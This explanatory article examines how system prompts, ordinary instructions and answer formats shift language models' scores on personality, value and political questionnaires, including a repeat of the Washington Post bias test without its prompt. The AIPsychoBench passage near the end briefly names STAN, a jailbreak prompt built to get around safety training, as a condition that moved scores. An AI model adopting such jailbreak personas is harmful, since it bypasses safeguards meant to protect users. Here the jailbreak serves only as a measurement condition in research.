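# How system prompts change the measured values, personality and political leaning of language models

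## System prompts and the tests used to score language models

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word from the preceding text. Companies train these models further to act as conversational assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Because these assistants respond to almost any question, researchers and journalists have given them questionnaires that psychologists and pollsters designed for people. The resulting scores are used to describe a model as, for example, high in agreeableness, ranking kindness above power, or leaning left. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) reviewed this work in *Large language model psychometrics* and named the field after psychometrics, the science of measuring psychological attributes with tests.

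A questionnaire is rarely the only text a model receives. The most important other text is the system prompt, which a developer or operator places before the conversation and which the model has learned in training to treat as standing instructions. Users normally don't see it. If the scores change when the system prompt changes, it is unclear whether a published score describes the model or the model together with its prompt.

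### Who writes the text before the conversation

Ye and colleagues give the standard formula for a language model's predictions, $P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = f(x_{<t};\theta)$. The probability of the next piece of text, $x_t$, depends on all the text so far, $x_{<t}$, and on the model's parameters, $\theta$, which are the numbers set in training. A researcher who swaps one system prompt for another changes $x_{<t}$ for every item of the questionnaire but leaves $\theta$ alone, so the probabilities of "agree" and "disagree" can change without any retraining. An empty system prompt is also a value of $x_{<t}$, so a test that uses one still measures the model in a particular context.

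A system prompt differs from a user message mainly in authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, distinguishes system messages, written by OpenAI, from developer messages, written by whoever builds an application on the model, and user messages, written by the person using it. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's take precedence over the developer's, and the developer's over the user's. For example, if a shop's customer-service assistant has the developer message "Discuss only orders and deliveries", it should decline a customer's request for a poem. OpenAI describes this as intended behaviour and concedes that its models do not fully match it. The term "system prompt" here covers both system and developer messages, since both precede the user's messages and outrank them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a revision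 of the *Model Spec* in August 2026 and list no change to these roles.

An instruction such as "Answer with a number from 1 to 5" can have a stronger or weaker effect on a model depending on whether a researcher puts it in the system prompt, where it is a developer's standing rule, or in the user message, where it is a user's request.

Who controls the system prompt depends on whether a person uses the model through an API or a chat product. An API, or application programming interface, lets programmers send text to the model from their own code. They can write a system prompt or leave it out, although the company may still add text they don't know about. In a chat product, which is the company's own website or app, the company writes the system prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts*, a documentation page for its Claude models, explains that Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps place a system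 prompt at the start of every conversation, and that updates to this prompt do not apply to the API. For current models, Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt, which is used in some chats with web search turned off.

Products add more than a system prompt to a model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists custom instructions, memory, monitoring and policy enforcement among the layers around the model. A journalist who types a political test into an app, logged in to an account with months of stored memory, is testing the model together with those layers, while a researcher who sends the same test through the API is testing fewer of them. Both can report a score for "Claude" or "ChatGPT", but the two scores may differ.

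### Five prompt conditions

The experiments on this subject mostly compare some of the following five conditions. The sample wordings are illustrations.

| Condition | Text before the questionnaire | What a changed score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | None | This is the usual point of comparison |
| Generic assistant prompt | "You are a helpful assistant." | Naming the assistant's role is enough to move the answers |
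| Ordinary instruction | "Reply in one short sentence." | A rule about length, format or style has side effects on traits or politics |
| Persona instruction | "Answer as a retired farmer with conservative views." | The model follows the description, at least on paper |
| Product prompt | The company's own text, often several pages | Users of the product meet different answers from those in an API study |

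A large shift under a persona instruction is expected of a model that follows instructions. It is evidence of steerability, meaning how far and in which directions instructions can move the answers, and it does little to undermine claims about how the model answers when nobody has assigned it a role. A shift under an ordinary instruction is a bigger problem for those claims. If a request for brevity makes a model look more conservative, then a published political score depends on a detail that few people would think to report.

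A single product prompt can contain a name and an identity, rules of style, and guidance on contested topics. Anthropic says its own prompt encourages Claude, among other things, to discuss topics factually and objectively. That instruction could plausibly affect answers to a political questionnaire directly. If it did, a score from the Claude app would partly measure the instruction's effect.

### The questionnaires

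Personality tests are the most common instruments. Most measure the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry, anger and low mood). The Big Five Inventory has 44 short statements, such as "Likes to cooperate with others", which counts toward agreeableness. Respondents rate each statement from 1, "strongly disagree", to 5, "strongly agree". Some statements describe the opposite of the trait, so the scorer reverses their ratings, counting a 1 as 5 and a 2 as 4. PhenX Toolkit's *Personality Traits*, a published protocol for the test, lists four such statements for agreeableness. The score for a trait is the average of its ratings after this reversal.

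The IPIP-NEO-120 is a longer, related test. Johnson (2014), in *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*, shortened a 300-item public-domain inventory to 120 items and tested the result on more than 600,000 internet volunteers. Each trait has six narrower facets, with four items each. For example, "Love large parties" is an item in the gregariousness facet of extraversion.

Value surveys measure what people consider important. Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire does this indirectly, using 40 short descriptions of people. One describes a man who likes surprises and considers an exciting life important. Respondents rate how much each person resembles them, from 1 ("not at all like me") to 6 ("very much like me"). The portraits cover ten values, including benevolence, security and power, and researchers average the ratings for each value or for broader groups of values.

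Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave this questionnaire to Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT 4o and DeepSeek R1. DeepSeek rated portraits of power and achievement lower than the other two did. In explaining its rating of a portrait of someone who wants to impress others, DeepSeek wrote that as an AI it had no personal goals or ambitions. Gemini also disclaimed any personal desire to impress, but reasoned that its developers judge its performance and chose "a little like me". Segerer concludes that DeepSeek was avoiding the role of an ambitious agent more than rejecting ambition as a value. The low score thus depends partly on the identity the model adopts, which a system prompt beginning "You are ..." can set.

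The World Values Survey is an international poll that social scientists have repeated in waves since 1981. In one well-known question, respondents say either that most people can be trusted or that one needs to be very careful in dealing with people. The survey has no overall score. Analysts report the share of each country's respondents who choose each answer, or combine selected questions into an index. Researchers studying language models then look for the countries whose averages are closest to the model's answers.

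The Political Compass Test is an online test with 62 statements. Each has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. One statement is that a genuine free market requires restrictions on the power of "predator multinationals" to create monopolies. The site scores the answers from −10 to +10 on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian.

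The owners of the Political Compass test do not publish its scoring rule. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a linear model to the resulting coordinates. The linear model predicted the coordinates of held-out answer sets almost perfectly. It showed that 18 statements affect the economic coordinate, 43 affect the social one, and the remaining statement, about multinationals, affects neither. Changing one economic answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average, while the same change to a social answer moves the social coordinate by 0.47.

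A few economic answers can therefore change a model's score a lot. If a model answered purely at random, the reconstructed weights imply that its scores would have a variance of 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis. The standard deviations, which are the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average, would be about 2.0 and 1.2 points. A one-point economic shift between two single runs would mean little if the answers were that noisy. Scores near the centre of the map are also hard to interpret. Random answers average out to the centre, so a model with no consistent response to the statements can look like a moderate.

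### Forced choice and open answers

All five instruments have fixed answers, and researchers who use them on models commonly impose forced choice, which means the model must pick one of the listed options and may not explain or decline. This makes scoring trivial and runs comparable. Debevc and colleagues instead read the probability that the model assigns to each of the four options and compute the expected coordinate, which removes the randomness of picking a single answer.

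Forced choice has a drawback, because the prompt must include an instruction to answer with only a number or letter, and that instruction can change the result. A model that would otherwise have laid out two sides of an argument, or refused to take one, is given a position on the political compass. People seldom put political questions to a chatbot in that form. The alternative is to let the model write freely and have a human or another model rate the text, which is closer to ordinary use but adds the rater's judgement to the measurement.

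Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying AI Psychology*, ran both kinds of test on nine models. For personality, they used the Big Five Inventory, with ratings from 1 to 5, and short scenarios that the models answered in free text. GPT-4 and Llama3-70b rated these answers on the same scale. Mixtral 8x7B scored 2 for extraversion on the inventory and 5 on the scenarios. This gap is large, but the evidence is limited to models of 2024 and to five scenarios for five traits, so each trait rested on very little text. The two raters agreed closely (a weighted kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), so erratic rating doesn't explain the gap, but a bias they shared could.

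More recently, Debevc and colleagues found that the test format also affects measured political leaning. In eight models of the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, requiring the models to reason in free text before choosing an option systematically changed their political coordinates, even though the statements and available answers were the same. By the formula above, whatever a model writes first becomes part of the context for its choice.

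### What half a point means

Most of these experiments measure the score shift, the difference between a model's scores on the same test under two prompts. Johnson's trust facet, one of the six parts of agreeableness, is short enough to score by hand. The table uses his item wordings with invented answers. Prompt A is an empty system prompt, and prompt B is an ordinary instruction.

| Item | Answer under A | Counts as | Answer under B | Counts as |
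|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust others | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Believe that others have good intentions | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Trust what people say | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Distrust people (reverse-scored) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Average | | 3.75 | | 4.25 |

If two answers on a four-item scale each move by one point in the same direction, the average score shifts by 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. On the full 24-item agreeableness scale, the same two changes would shift the average by only 0.08, so the length of the scale matters when comparing studies.

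To judge whether 0.5 is large, researchers often divide it by the standard deviation of people's scores, which gives a standardised shift. With a hypothetical standard deviation of 0.8 for people's averages on these four items, the standardised shift would be 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.6. If human scores followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 73rd. With a standard deviation of 1.0, the person would reach only the 69th. Averages on a scale from 1 to 5 cannot have a standard deviation above 2, so the standardised shift must be at least 0.25.

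In *Assessing the Structure of the Five Factor Model of Personality*, Kajonius and Johnson (2019) analysed answers to this inventory from 320,128 people in the United States. They add up the four items of a facet instead of averaging them, so their facet scores run from 4 to 20. Dividing a shift in averages by a standard deviation in sums would make the effect appear a quarter of its true size. Their respondents were volunteers who had come to a website for feedback on their personality, and Kajonius and Johnson warn that the sample is probably not representative of the country.

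A more serious mistake is to divide the shift by the wrong standard deviation. A model that gives nearly the same answers on every run might have a standard deviation across runs of 0.05. A shift of 0.5 would then equal 10 standard deviations, which would be absurd as a difference between people. This result shows that the shift is not an accident of sampling, but it doesn't show whether the shift is large.

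A prompt could also produce the half-point difference by making the model agree slightly more with everything, whatever the item says. The four answers under A would each rise by one, to 5, 5, 4 and 3. The last is reverse-scored and counts as 3. The average would again be 4.25, and the model would look more trusting even though it also agreed more that it distrusts people.

Psychologists call this habit acquiescence. Johnson saw little convincing evidence that it matters much in human personality testing, and partly for that reason he did not balance his scales. Only 29% of his agreeableness items are worded so that agreeing raises the score, against 75% for extraversion. If a model's agreement with every item rose by one point, its extraversion score would rise by 0.5 and its agreeableness score would fall by about 0.4, as long as no answer hit the end of the scale. Someone reading the two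 scores would see a personality change, and would have to check the individual answers to find that the model had started agreeing more with every item.

### Whether the human yardstick carries over

Dividing by a human standard deviation gives a sense of scale, but the result may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. Many test items assume a human life, such as "Leave a mess in my room" in the IPIP-NEO-120. Ye and colleagues use the term "construct equivalence" for the question of whether "personality" or "values" means the same thing for a language model as for a human. They treat such a construct as a systematic pattern in the model's responses and make no claim about an inner state behind it. That seems sensible, but it leaves open how wide a range of prompts a pattern must cover to count as systematic.

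For people, at least some outside evidence supports the scores. Johnson compared self-ratings with ratings by acquaintances and found weak correlations for agreeableness, 0.25 in one sample of 160 people, and stronger ones for neuroticism, at 0.49. Using human norms also means assuming that the respondent belongs to some group. *A Review of the Clinical Utility and Psychometric Properties* (2026), written for clinicians who use the same inventory, provides separate norms by gender. It is not obvious which group of people a chatbot should be compared with.

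Researchers can still compare a model with itself or with other models, but a system prompt can affect these comparisons in different ways. Suppose model X scores 3.75 on trust and model Y scores 4.00, both without a system prompt. If a new prompt raises both scores by 0.5, the ranking stays the same. If it raises only X's score, X moves to 4.25 and the ranking reverses. Similarly, a model that moves from −6 to −3 on the economic axis is half as far from the centre but still on the left. A prompt can therefore change a model's exact score without changing its rank or which side of the centre it falls on.

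## A newspaper's political test, repeated without its system prompt

On 24 June 2026 the Washington Post published a test of political bias in six language models. Its reporter Kevin Schaul asked each model 30 political questions and counted how many answers argued only for the left, only for the right, or for both sides. GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT, argued only for the left in 80% of its answers. A critic of the article then repeated the test on two of the models, first with the Post's system prompt and then with parts of it removed. Without any system prompt, GPT-5.5's share was 34%. Because the model and the questions were the same, the comparison is unusually direct evidence of how much the prompt contributed to a widely reported political score.

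### The test as published

Schaul took his questions from political scientists who had already used them to study chatbots. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* quotes him as writing that the results can conflict with the companies' promises. OpenAI had said in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. President Trump had also signed an executive order calling for neutral, nonpartisan models.

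The Post queried the models through APIs, with a five-sentence system prompt. The prompt limited answers to 30 words, asked for writing at a ninth-grade level (about age 14), and told the model not to mention the prompt, write in the first person or give "the essay" a title. It did not mention politics or assign a persona. These are ordinary instructions that a newspaper might add simply to get short, readable answers that fit in a graphic.

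A reporter then read the answers and labelled each one. The percentages below come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Each model answered 30 questions, so the percentages convert into whole numbers of answers.

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Answers out of 30 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 24 | 63% to 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 21 | 52% to 83% |
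| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 15 | 33% to 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 13 | 27% to 61% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 12 | 25% to 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 2 | 2% to 21% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which suits small samples. For an observed share $\hat p$ out of $n$ answers, with $z = 1.96$, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

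For GPT-5.5, $\hat p = 0.8$ and $n = 30$ give an interval of 0.63 to 0.90. The formula assumes that the 30 questions were drawn at random from a larger pool of political questions. They weren't, so the interval is only a rough guide to how much the score might change with another 30 questions. The intervals still separate Gemini from the other five models and, narrowly, GPT-5.5 from Claude and Grok. The order of Arya, Claude and Grok could easily be due to chance.

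GPT-5.5's answers supported higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system. Grok, which Elon Musk has promoted as an alternative to "woke" AI, gave more right-leaning answers than any other model and took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights. But more of its answers gave only left-leaning arguments than only right-leaning ones. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour of the United States using its military to conquer new territory.

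Articles about the Post's test reported its result but not all of its method. The Decoder's article doesn't mention the 30-word limit. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) reported that ChatGPT frequently presented left-leaning arguments. Hindi (2026), writing for the University of Michigan under the same title, described the test as one of chatbots "like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude". The Post had tested the underlying models with its own five-sentence system prompt. ChatGPT users get OpenAI's system prompt instead, and they rarely ask for answers limited to 30 words.

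### Removing the prompt

The critic ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with the Post's full prompt, then without its word limit, then with no system prompt. Finally, the critic took the answers from the last run and excluded those to "fringe" questions, where one of the two positions has little support even in the party that supposedly holds it.

| Condition | GPT-5.5, left only | Claude Opus 4.8, left only |
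|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Repetition with the Post's full prompt | Similar to the Post's | 38.0% |
| Word limit removed | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Whole system prompt removed | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Same answers, fringe questions dropped | 15.8% | 0% |

The repeat test reproduced the Post's result when it used the Post's prompt, so sloppy scoring or an unlucky run can't explain the 80%. The reported percentages are consistent with 150 answers per model and condition, or five to each of the 30 questions.

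Five answers to the same question tend to be similar, so 150 answers carry less information than answers to 150 separate questions would. In the worst case, the repeats add no information and the effective sample is 30. The interval around GPT-5.5's 34% would then run from about 20% to 52%, still below the 63% at the bottom of the interval for the Post's result. Claude's intervals would be 23% to 56% with the prompt and 3% to 25% without it. These overlap slightly, but both conditions used the same questions, so comparing them directly is more precise than comparing two separate intervals. The fall from 38.0% with the prompt to 9.3% without it is unlikely to be noise.

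The two models responded most to different parts of the prompt. Removing the word limit lowered Claude's share by 21 points, and removing the other four sentences lowered it by another 7. For GPT-5.5, which had the worst score, the drops were 18 and 28 points, so the word limit accounted for less than half of the prompt's effect. This split is tentative because the critic removed the sentences in only one order. The word limit might have a larger or smaller effect if it were the only instruction in the prompt.

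### Dropping a third of the questions

Roughly a quarter of the drop in each model's score came from the choice of questions, because the experiment's final step changed the test and left the prompt alone. The critic overstated the prompt's effect by attributing the full drop, from 80.0% to 15.8% for GPT-5.5 and from 43.3% to 0% for Claude, to prompts with no political content. Removing the prompt accounts for 46 of the 64 points GPT-5.5 lost. For Claude, it accounts for about 29 of 38 points, measured from the repetition's own starting point.

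There is a decent argument for dropping some of the questions. Besides military conquest, they covered whether Russia is an ally, whether to ban labour unions and whether America needs authoritarian government. A model that argues only against authoritarianism has not obviously taken the Democrats' side, because most Republicans would agree with it. The critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. That rule is clear and applies to both parties, but the critic chose it after the Post had published its results, and a threshold of 20% or 40% might have kept different questions.

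The percentages in the last step fit 95 answers per model, or 19 of the 30 questions, so the results for the 11 fringe questions that the critic dropped can be found by subtraction. Without a system prompt, GPT-5.5 gave 51 left-only answers out of 150. Of these, 15 were among the 95 answers to the remaining live questions, and 36 were among the 55 answers to fringe questions, a rate of 65%. GPT-5.5 was about four times as likely to give a left-only answer on a fringe question as on a live one, even with no prompt pushing it to be brief. Claude gave left-only answers to fringe questions 14 times out of 55, or 25%, and gave none on the live questions.

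The sequence lacks the most useful comparison, which is the 19 live questions under the Post's full prompt, but the Post's counts give a minimum for GPT-5.5. The Post counted 24 left-only answers. Even if all 11 fringe questions were among them, at least 13 of the 19 live questions (68%) also got a left-only answer. The system prompt therefore moved GPT-5.5 by more than 50 points on questions that divide the American parties.

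The same reasoning establishes almost nothing about Claude. In the repetition, 57 of its 150 answers were left-only, and as many as 55 of those could have been answers to fringe questions, so its left-only rate on the live questions under the Post's prompt could be anywhere from 2% to 60%. The prompt may mostly have made Claude blunter about conquest and authoritarianism, which few people would call a political shift.

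### The word "essay"

The critic tested the prompt's sentences separately to find out why it mattered so much beyond its word limit. The critic first suspected the instruction to write at a ninth-grade reading level, since simple language leaves less room for hedging, but the instruction not to give the essay a title appeared to matter more. Titles have no evident connection with political balance, so the critic suggested that this instruction mattered because it identifies the response as an essay, and essays often argue for one side. Results from paraphrases that left out the word "essay" seemed to support this explanation. The instructions about the first person and about not mentioning the prompt had much smaller effects.

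The evidence for this explanation is weak. As the critic acknowledged, the differences in both the reading-level and paraphrase comparisons were within the margin of error. If two versions of a prompt each had 150 independent answers and left-only shares near one half, the shares would have to differ by about 11 points before sampling noise became an unlikely cause. The threshold here is probably higher, because the answers come in groups of five to the same question. An experimenter who tries several sentences, and then several paraphrases of the one that stands out, will also sometimes find a pattern by chance.

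The combined effect of the four sentences does hold up. Even without the word limit, including or omitting them makes the difference between a score of 62% and one of 34% for GPT-5.5. It is unknown which of the sentences cause this difference, and all four look harmless, which makes it hard to write a prompt that is harmless.

### Too little room, or a lean

The critic argued that the Post's word limit leaves no room for balance and so makes answers one-sided. One could defend the test by saying that the limit exposes a lean that longer answers hide. A 300-word answer can list every argument without committing to any, while a 30-word answer has room only for what the model treats as most important.

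Gemini presented both sides in 28 of 30 answers under the same limit, which counts against the strong version of the critic's view. Thirty words are enough, as this invented 23-word answer on the death penalty shows: "Supporters say it deters crime and gives victims' families justice. Opponents say it risks executing innocent people and costs more than life imprisonment." Claude presented both sides in 17 of its 30 answers. The limit makes balance harder, and the models differed in how much of their limited space they used for it.

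Lack of space also cannot explain why the missing side was nearly always the right. GPT-5.5 gave 25 one-sided answers in the Post's test, 24 for the left and one for the right. If lack of space had cut one side at random, a split at least this lopsided in the left's favour would occur less than once in a million tries. The fringe questions account for part of the imbalance, since a model has good reason to take one side on them. But even if all 11 produced left-only answers and are excluded, 13 answers for the left and one for the right remain, a split that chance would produce about once in a thousand tries.

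Without the system prompt, GPT-5.5 gave far fewer one-sided answers, but those it gave still favoured the left. On the live questions, it presented both sides 81.1% of the time and only the left 15.8% of the time. That leaves at most 3.1% of answers that presented only the right, a ratio of at least five to one in favour of the left.

The Post's headline number therefore combines how often a model argues only one side with which side it argues when it does. The system prompt greatly changed how often GPT-5.5 argued only one side, but that side was the left with or without the prompt. Because of the prompt's effect, the 80% is misleading as evidence that ChatGPT usually presents only the left's case, though GPT-5.5 probably does lean left to some degree.

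The critic hypothesizes something similar, that training gives the models a modest centre-left inclination, which they can usually compensate for when they have room to reason and qualify. Short, simple, essay-like answers would make that harder. This explanation fits the numbers for both models, but the experiment doesn't test it against the simpler idea that an essay needs a thesis and the model gives the one it prefers.

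### The same answers under stricter scoring

The Post's labels record whether an answer contains arguments from each side. An answer counts as "both" even if it includes only one grudging sentence of the right's argument and then recommends the left's policy. To catch such cases, the critic had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, score the answers again under stricter rules. The percentages below are consistent with having been calculated from the 95 answers each model gave to live questions without a system prompt.

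| Scoring rule | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Only left-leaning arguments | 15.8% | 0% |
| Any preference for the left's arguments | 72.6% | 29.5% |
| Overall position left of centre | 67.4% | 15.8% |

Changing the scoring rule therefore moves GPT-5.5's result by up to 57 points on the same answers, more than the 46 points by which the system prompt moved it. Under the rule for overall position, which took account of evidence, framing and final recommendations, most of the left-of-centre answers were only mildly so. The judges placed 10.5% of GPT-5.5's answers and none of Claude's solidly on the left, and they rated 81.1% of Claude's answers as even-handed.

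The wording of the questions may explain some of the preference for the left's arguments. One question asks whether the government should decide what classes colleges teach or whether "academic freedom" should prevail. Few people of any party would say they oppose academic freedom, so the wording favors one answer. Removing the system prompt doesn't change this, because the question is in the user message.

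All these figures depend on AI judges from the same two companies as the models they judged. On the simple three-way labels, GPT-5.6 Sol matched the Post's human labels for 178 of 180 answers, and the critic, which read 30 answers without seeing Sol's labels, agreed with all 30. The judges agreed less often on longer answers. Claude Fable 5 accepted 85% of Sol's labels overall, and most of the disagreements concerned answers written without the word limit, which Fable was more likely to label "both" if they mentioned a right-leaning idea but gave it little credence. Agreement was 91% on answers written with no system prompt. Disagreement of that size could shift the 34% by some points but could not raise it back to 80%.

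It is harder to judge whether an answer leans slightly left than whether it contains an argument, and there is more reason to doubt the models' ratings of slant. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that models' ratings of political slant frequently diverge from those of ordinary Americans. He was objecting to companies that use their own models to grade their neutrality, but the finding applies equally to outsiders who use those models, so the 72.6% is best read as the judgment of two AI models.

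### The study that supplied the questions

Hall had helped to write the questions. In 2025 he ran a much larger study with Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer, also of Stanford, in which members of the public did the scoring. Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025) reports that the researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked Americans to rate the slant of the answers. They also asked these people to suggest other questions, and added some of them to the study. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people, who compared answers head to head.

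On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. Because Democrats also perceived a slant, it is hard to dismiss the result as conservatives objecting to facts they dislike. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Average ratings of models from Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

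Some of these findings held up better than others in the Post's test a year later. Google's models were the most balanced in the original study, again when Hall and his colleagues repeated it with the models of late summer 2025, and again in the Post's test, where a reporter applied a different definition of balance to a newer model. The other positions changed. DeepSeek went from near neutral to 70% left-only answers. Grok had the strongest left-wing slant in the repeat of late summer 2025, then the second-lowest left-only share in the Post's test. New model versions, the shorter answers and the change of scoring could each be responsible, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed. Rankings of companies by political lean evidently go out of date quickly, except perhaps for Google's place as the most balanced.

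Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also changed the prompt, but in the opposite direction from the Post's. They instructed the models to take a neutral stance and had people rate the new answers. Raters, particularly Republicans, perceived less slant. They also rated the answers as better and said they would be more inclined to use the model. The answers contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides". On the death penalty, an Alibaba model without this instruction had argued that abolition "promotes fairness", while a Google model with the instruction gave strong arguments for each side and noted that the states remain divided.

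The neutrality instruction is an example of steerability, while the Post's prompt changed the scores using only ordinary instructions. Together they show that a few sentences of prompt can produce a range of results from the same model. GPT-5.5's 80% and a Google model's careful answer about executions are each one result within such a range, though each model seems to have its own range.

People also dispute whether models should be at the neutral end of that range. Harrison reports that Hall concedes that what people perceive as neutral may not be factually correct, and that neutrality can favour the status quo. The Decoder objected to the Post's test on similar grounds, because some right-leaning positions in it conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. An answer without slant may also satisfy nobody. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) gives the example of a refusal,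 which favours neither party. It defines an answer as neutral if people on opposing sides of an issue both approve of it. By that standard, a 30-word answer that gives each side 15 words could still fail for being too thin.

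## Ordinary instructions in personality and value questionnaires

The Washington Post's prompt affected free-text answers, where a model with a word limit can leave out one side of an argument. A questionnaire answer is usually a single digit, which leaves no room for such omissions, but prompts that assign no particular character still change it. Some of these changes are trivial, and others are larger than the differences between models.

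### Fifty models under three prompts

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models under three different prompts, sending one item per request and asking for a single whole number each time. In the neutral prompt, they told the model that it was completing a psychometric questionnaire but did not specify who was answering. In the human-simulation prompt, they asked how a typical human would answer and told the model not to answer as an AI. In the self-description prompt, they asked the model to answer as itself, using whatever in its own processing came closest to the experience in the item, and added that a hedged estimate was more useful than a refusal.

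All three texts were sent as user messages, without a system prompt. The human-simulation prompt is a borderline case of an ordinary instruction because it names a kind of respondent but gives it no character, history or opinions.

Under the neutral prompt, one shared tendency accounted for nearly half of the variation in the models' questionnaire scores. Plisiecki and colleagues reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 45 scores that varied most across models. This first component explained 47.1% of the variance, and the next explained 12.0%. With 50 models and 45 unrelated scores, chance alone would give a first component of roughly 8%.

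They named it the Pinocchio dimension. Roughly, models that score high on it agree with more statements about feelings and inner life, including unflattering ones such as finding their emotions overwhelming when upset. Cohere's Command R7B scored highest, at 8.1, and GPT-5.4 Pro lowest, at −10.3. Models from the same company can score far apart, as Gemini 2.5 Flash (5.5) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (−7.5) did.

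The prompt changed how far apart the models were.

| Prompt | Typical variance between models on an item | Requests without a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.87 | 7.1% |
| Human simulation | 0.34 | 3.1% |
| Self-description | 1.04 | 3.3% |

Asking for a typical human's answer cut the variance between models by 61%, lowering the typical standard deviation from 0.93 to 0.58 points. One of the items that converged most was "Is curious about many different things", where the variance was 18 times larger under the neutral prompt. Plisiecki and colleagues also built a score that gave the most weight to the items on which disagreement shrank most. It correlated at 0.86 with the Pinocchio dimension, though some of that correlation arises because both scores use the same neutral answers. Plausibly, much of the difference between models under a neutral prompt comes from how each one responds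 to questions about feelings it may not have, while their answers about people in general are similar because they draw on roughly the same information.

Randomness could account for part of the drop in variance. Each model answered each item only once per prompt, so the variance between models includes random variation in individual answers. Three items appeared twice with identical neutral prompts, and the two sets of answers correlated at only 0.55, which suggests that nearly half the variance on those items was noise. The human-simulation prompt may have made individual answers less random as well as making the models more alike. But removing all of that noise would cut the variance by only about 45%, less than the observed 61%.

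This effect is large relative to the differences between models, because those differences themselves shrank. The self-description prompt widened them slightly and also changed the models' ranking. On the score weighted toward sensitive items, the rankings under the neutral and self-description prompts correlated at 0.48. That score favours the items whose answers are most likely to change with framing, so rankings on whole questionnaires may be steadier.

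### Prompts that turn refusals into answers

The neutral prompt left about twice as many items unanswered as the other two. Older models left far more unanswered. *AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) put 777 questions from 21 questionnaires to six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. With no added text, an average of only 70.12% of the answers were usable. Unusable answers included statements that an AI cannot attend parties, or that both options had their merits.

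Xie and colleagues then added a short role-play prompt that told the model to respond as someone taking a psychological test and give its authentic feelings and thoughts. The rate of usable answers rose to 90.40%. GPT-4's rate rose from 57% to 98%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 50% to 78%.

To measure the prompt's effect, the researchers divided the average change on each of 112 subscales by the highest possible rating. Upward changes averaged 3.3% and downward changes 2.1%, or about 0.17 and 0.11 points on a five-point scale. STAN, a "jailbreak" prompt that people wrote to get around models' safety training, produced larger changes of 9.8% and 6.9%. Translating the questionnaires also often had a larger effect, with scores on 43 subscales differing from the English scores by 5% to 20.2%. A change of 0.17 points is small compared with the gaps of one or two points that other researchers have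 found between models, but an average over six models doesn't show whether any of them changed rank.

There is a bigger difficulty with the 3.3% and 2.1%. Xie and colleagues could compare only the items that received a usable answer both with and without the prompt, so their bias figure leaves out exactly the items that the prompt was written to unlock. Suppose a model's average on the items it answers without the prompt is $a$. With the prompt, its answers to those same items change by $d$ on average, and it also answers some new items, whose average is $n$. If the new items make up a share $w$ of everything it now answers, its score shifts by

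$$\Delta = (1-w)\,d + w\,(n-a)$$

The published bias is an estimate of $d$, but the second term can be large even when $d$ is zero. Based on the average response rates, $w$ is at least (90.40 − 70.12) ÷ 90.40, or 22%, and for GPT-4 it is at least 42%. If the newly answered items scored one point higher than the others, the average score would rise by 0.22 points, and GPT-4's by 0.42, even if no old answer changed. The items a model refuses probably differ from those it answers, because refusals are concentrated among items about bodies, feelings and relationships.

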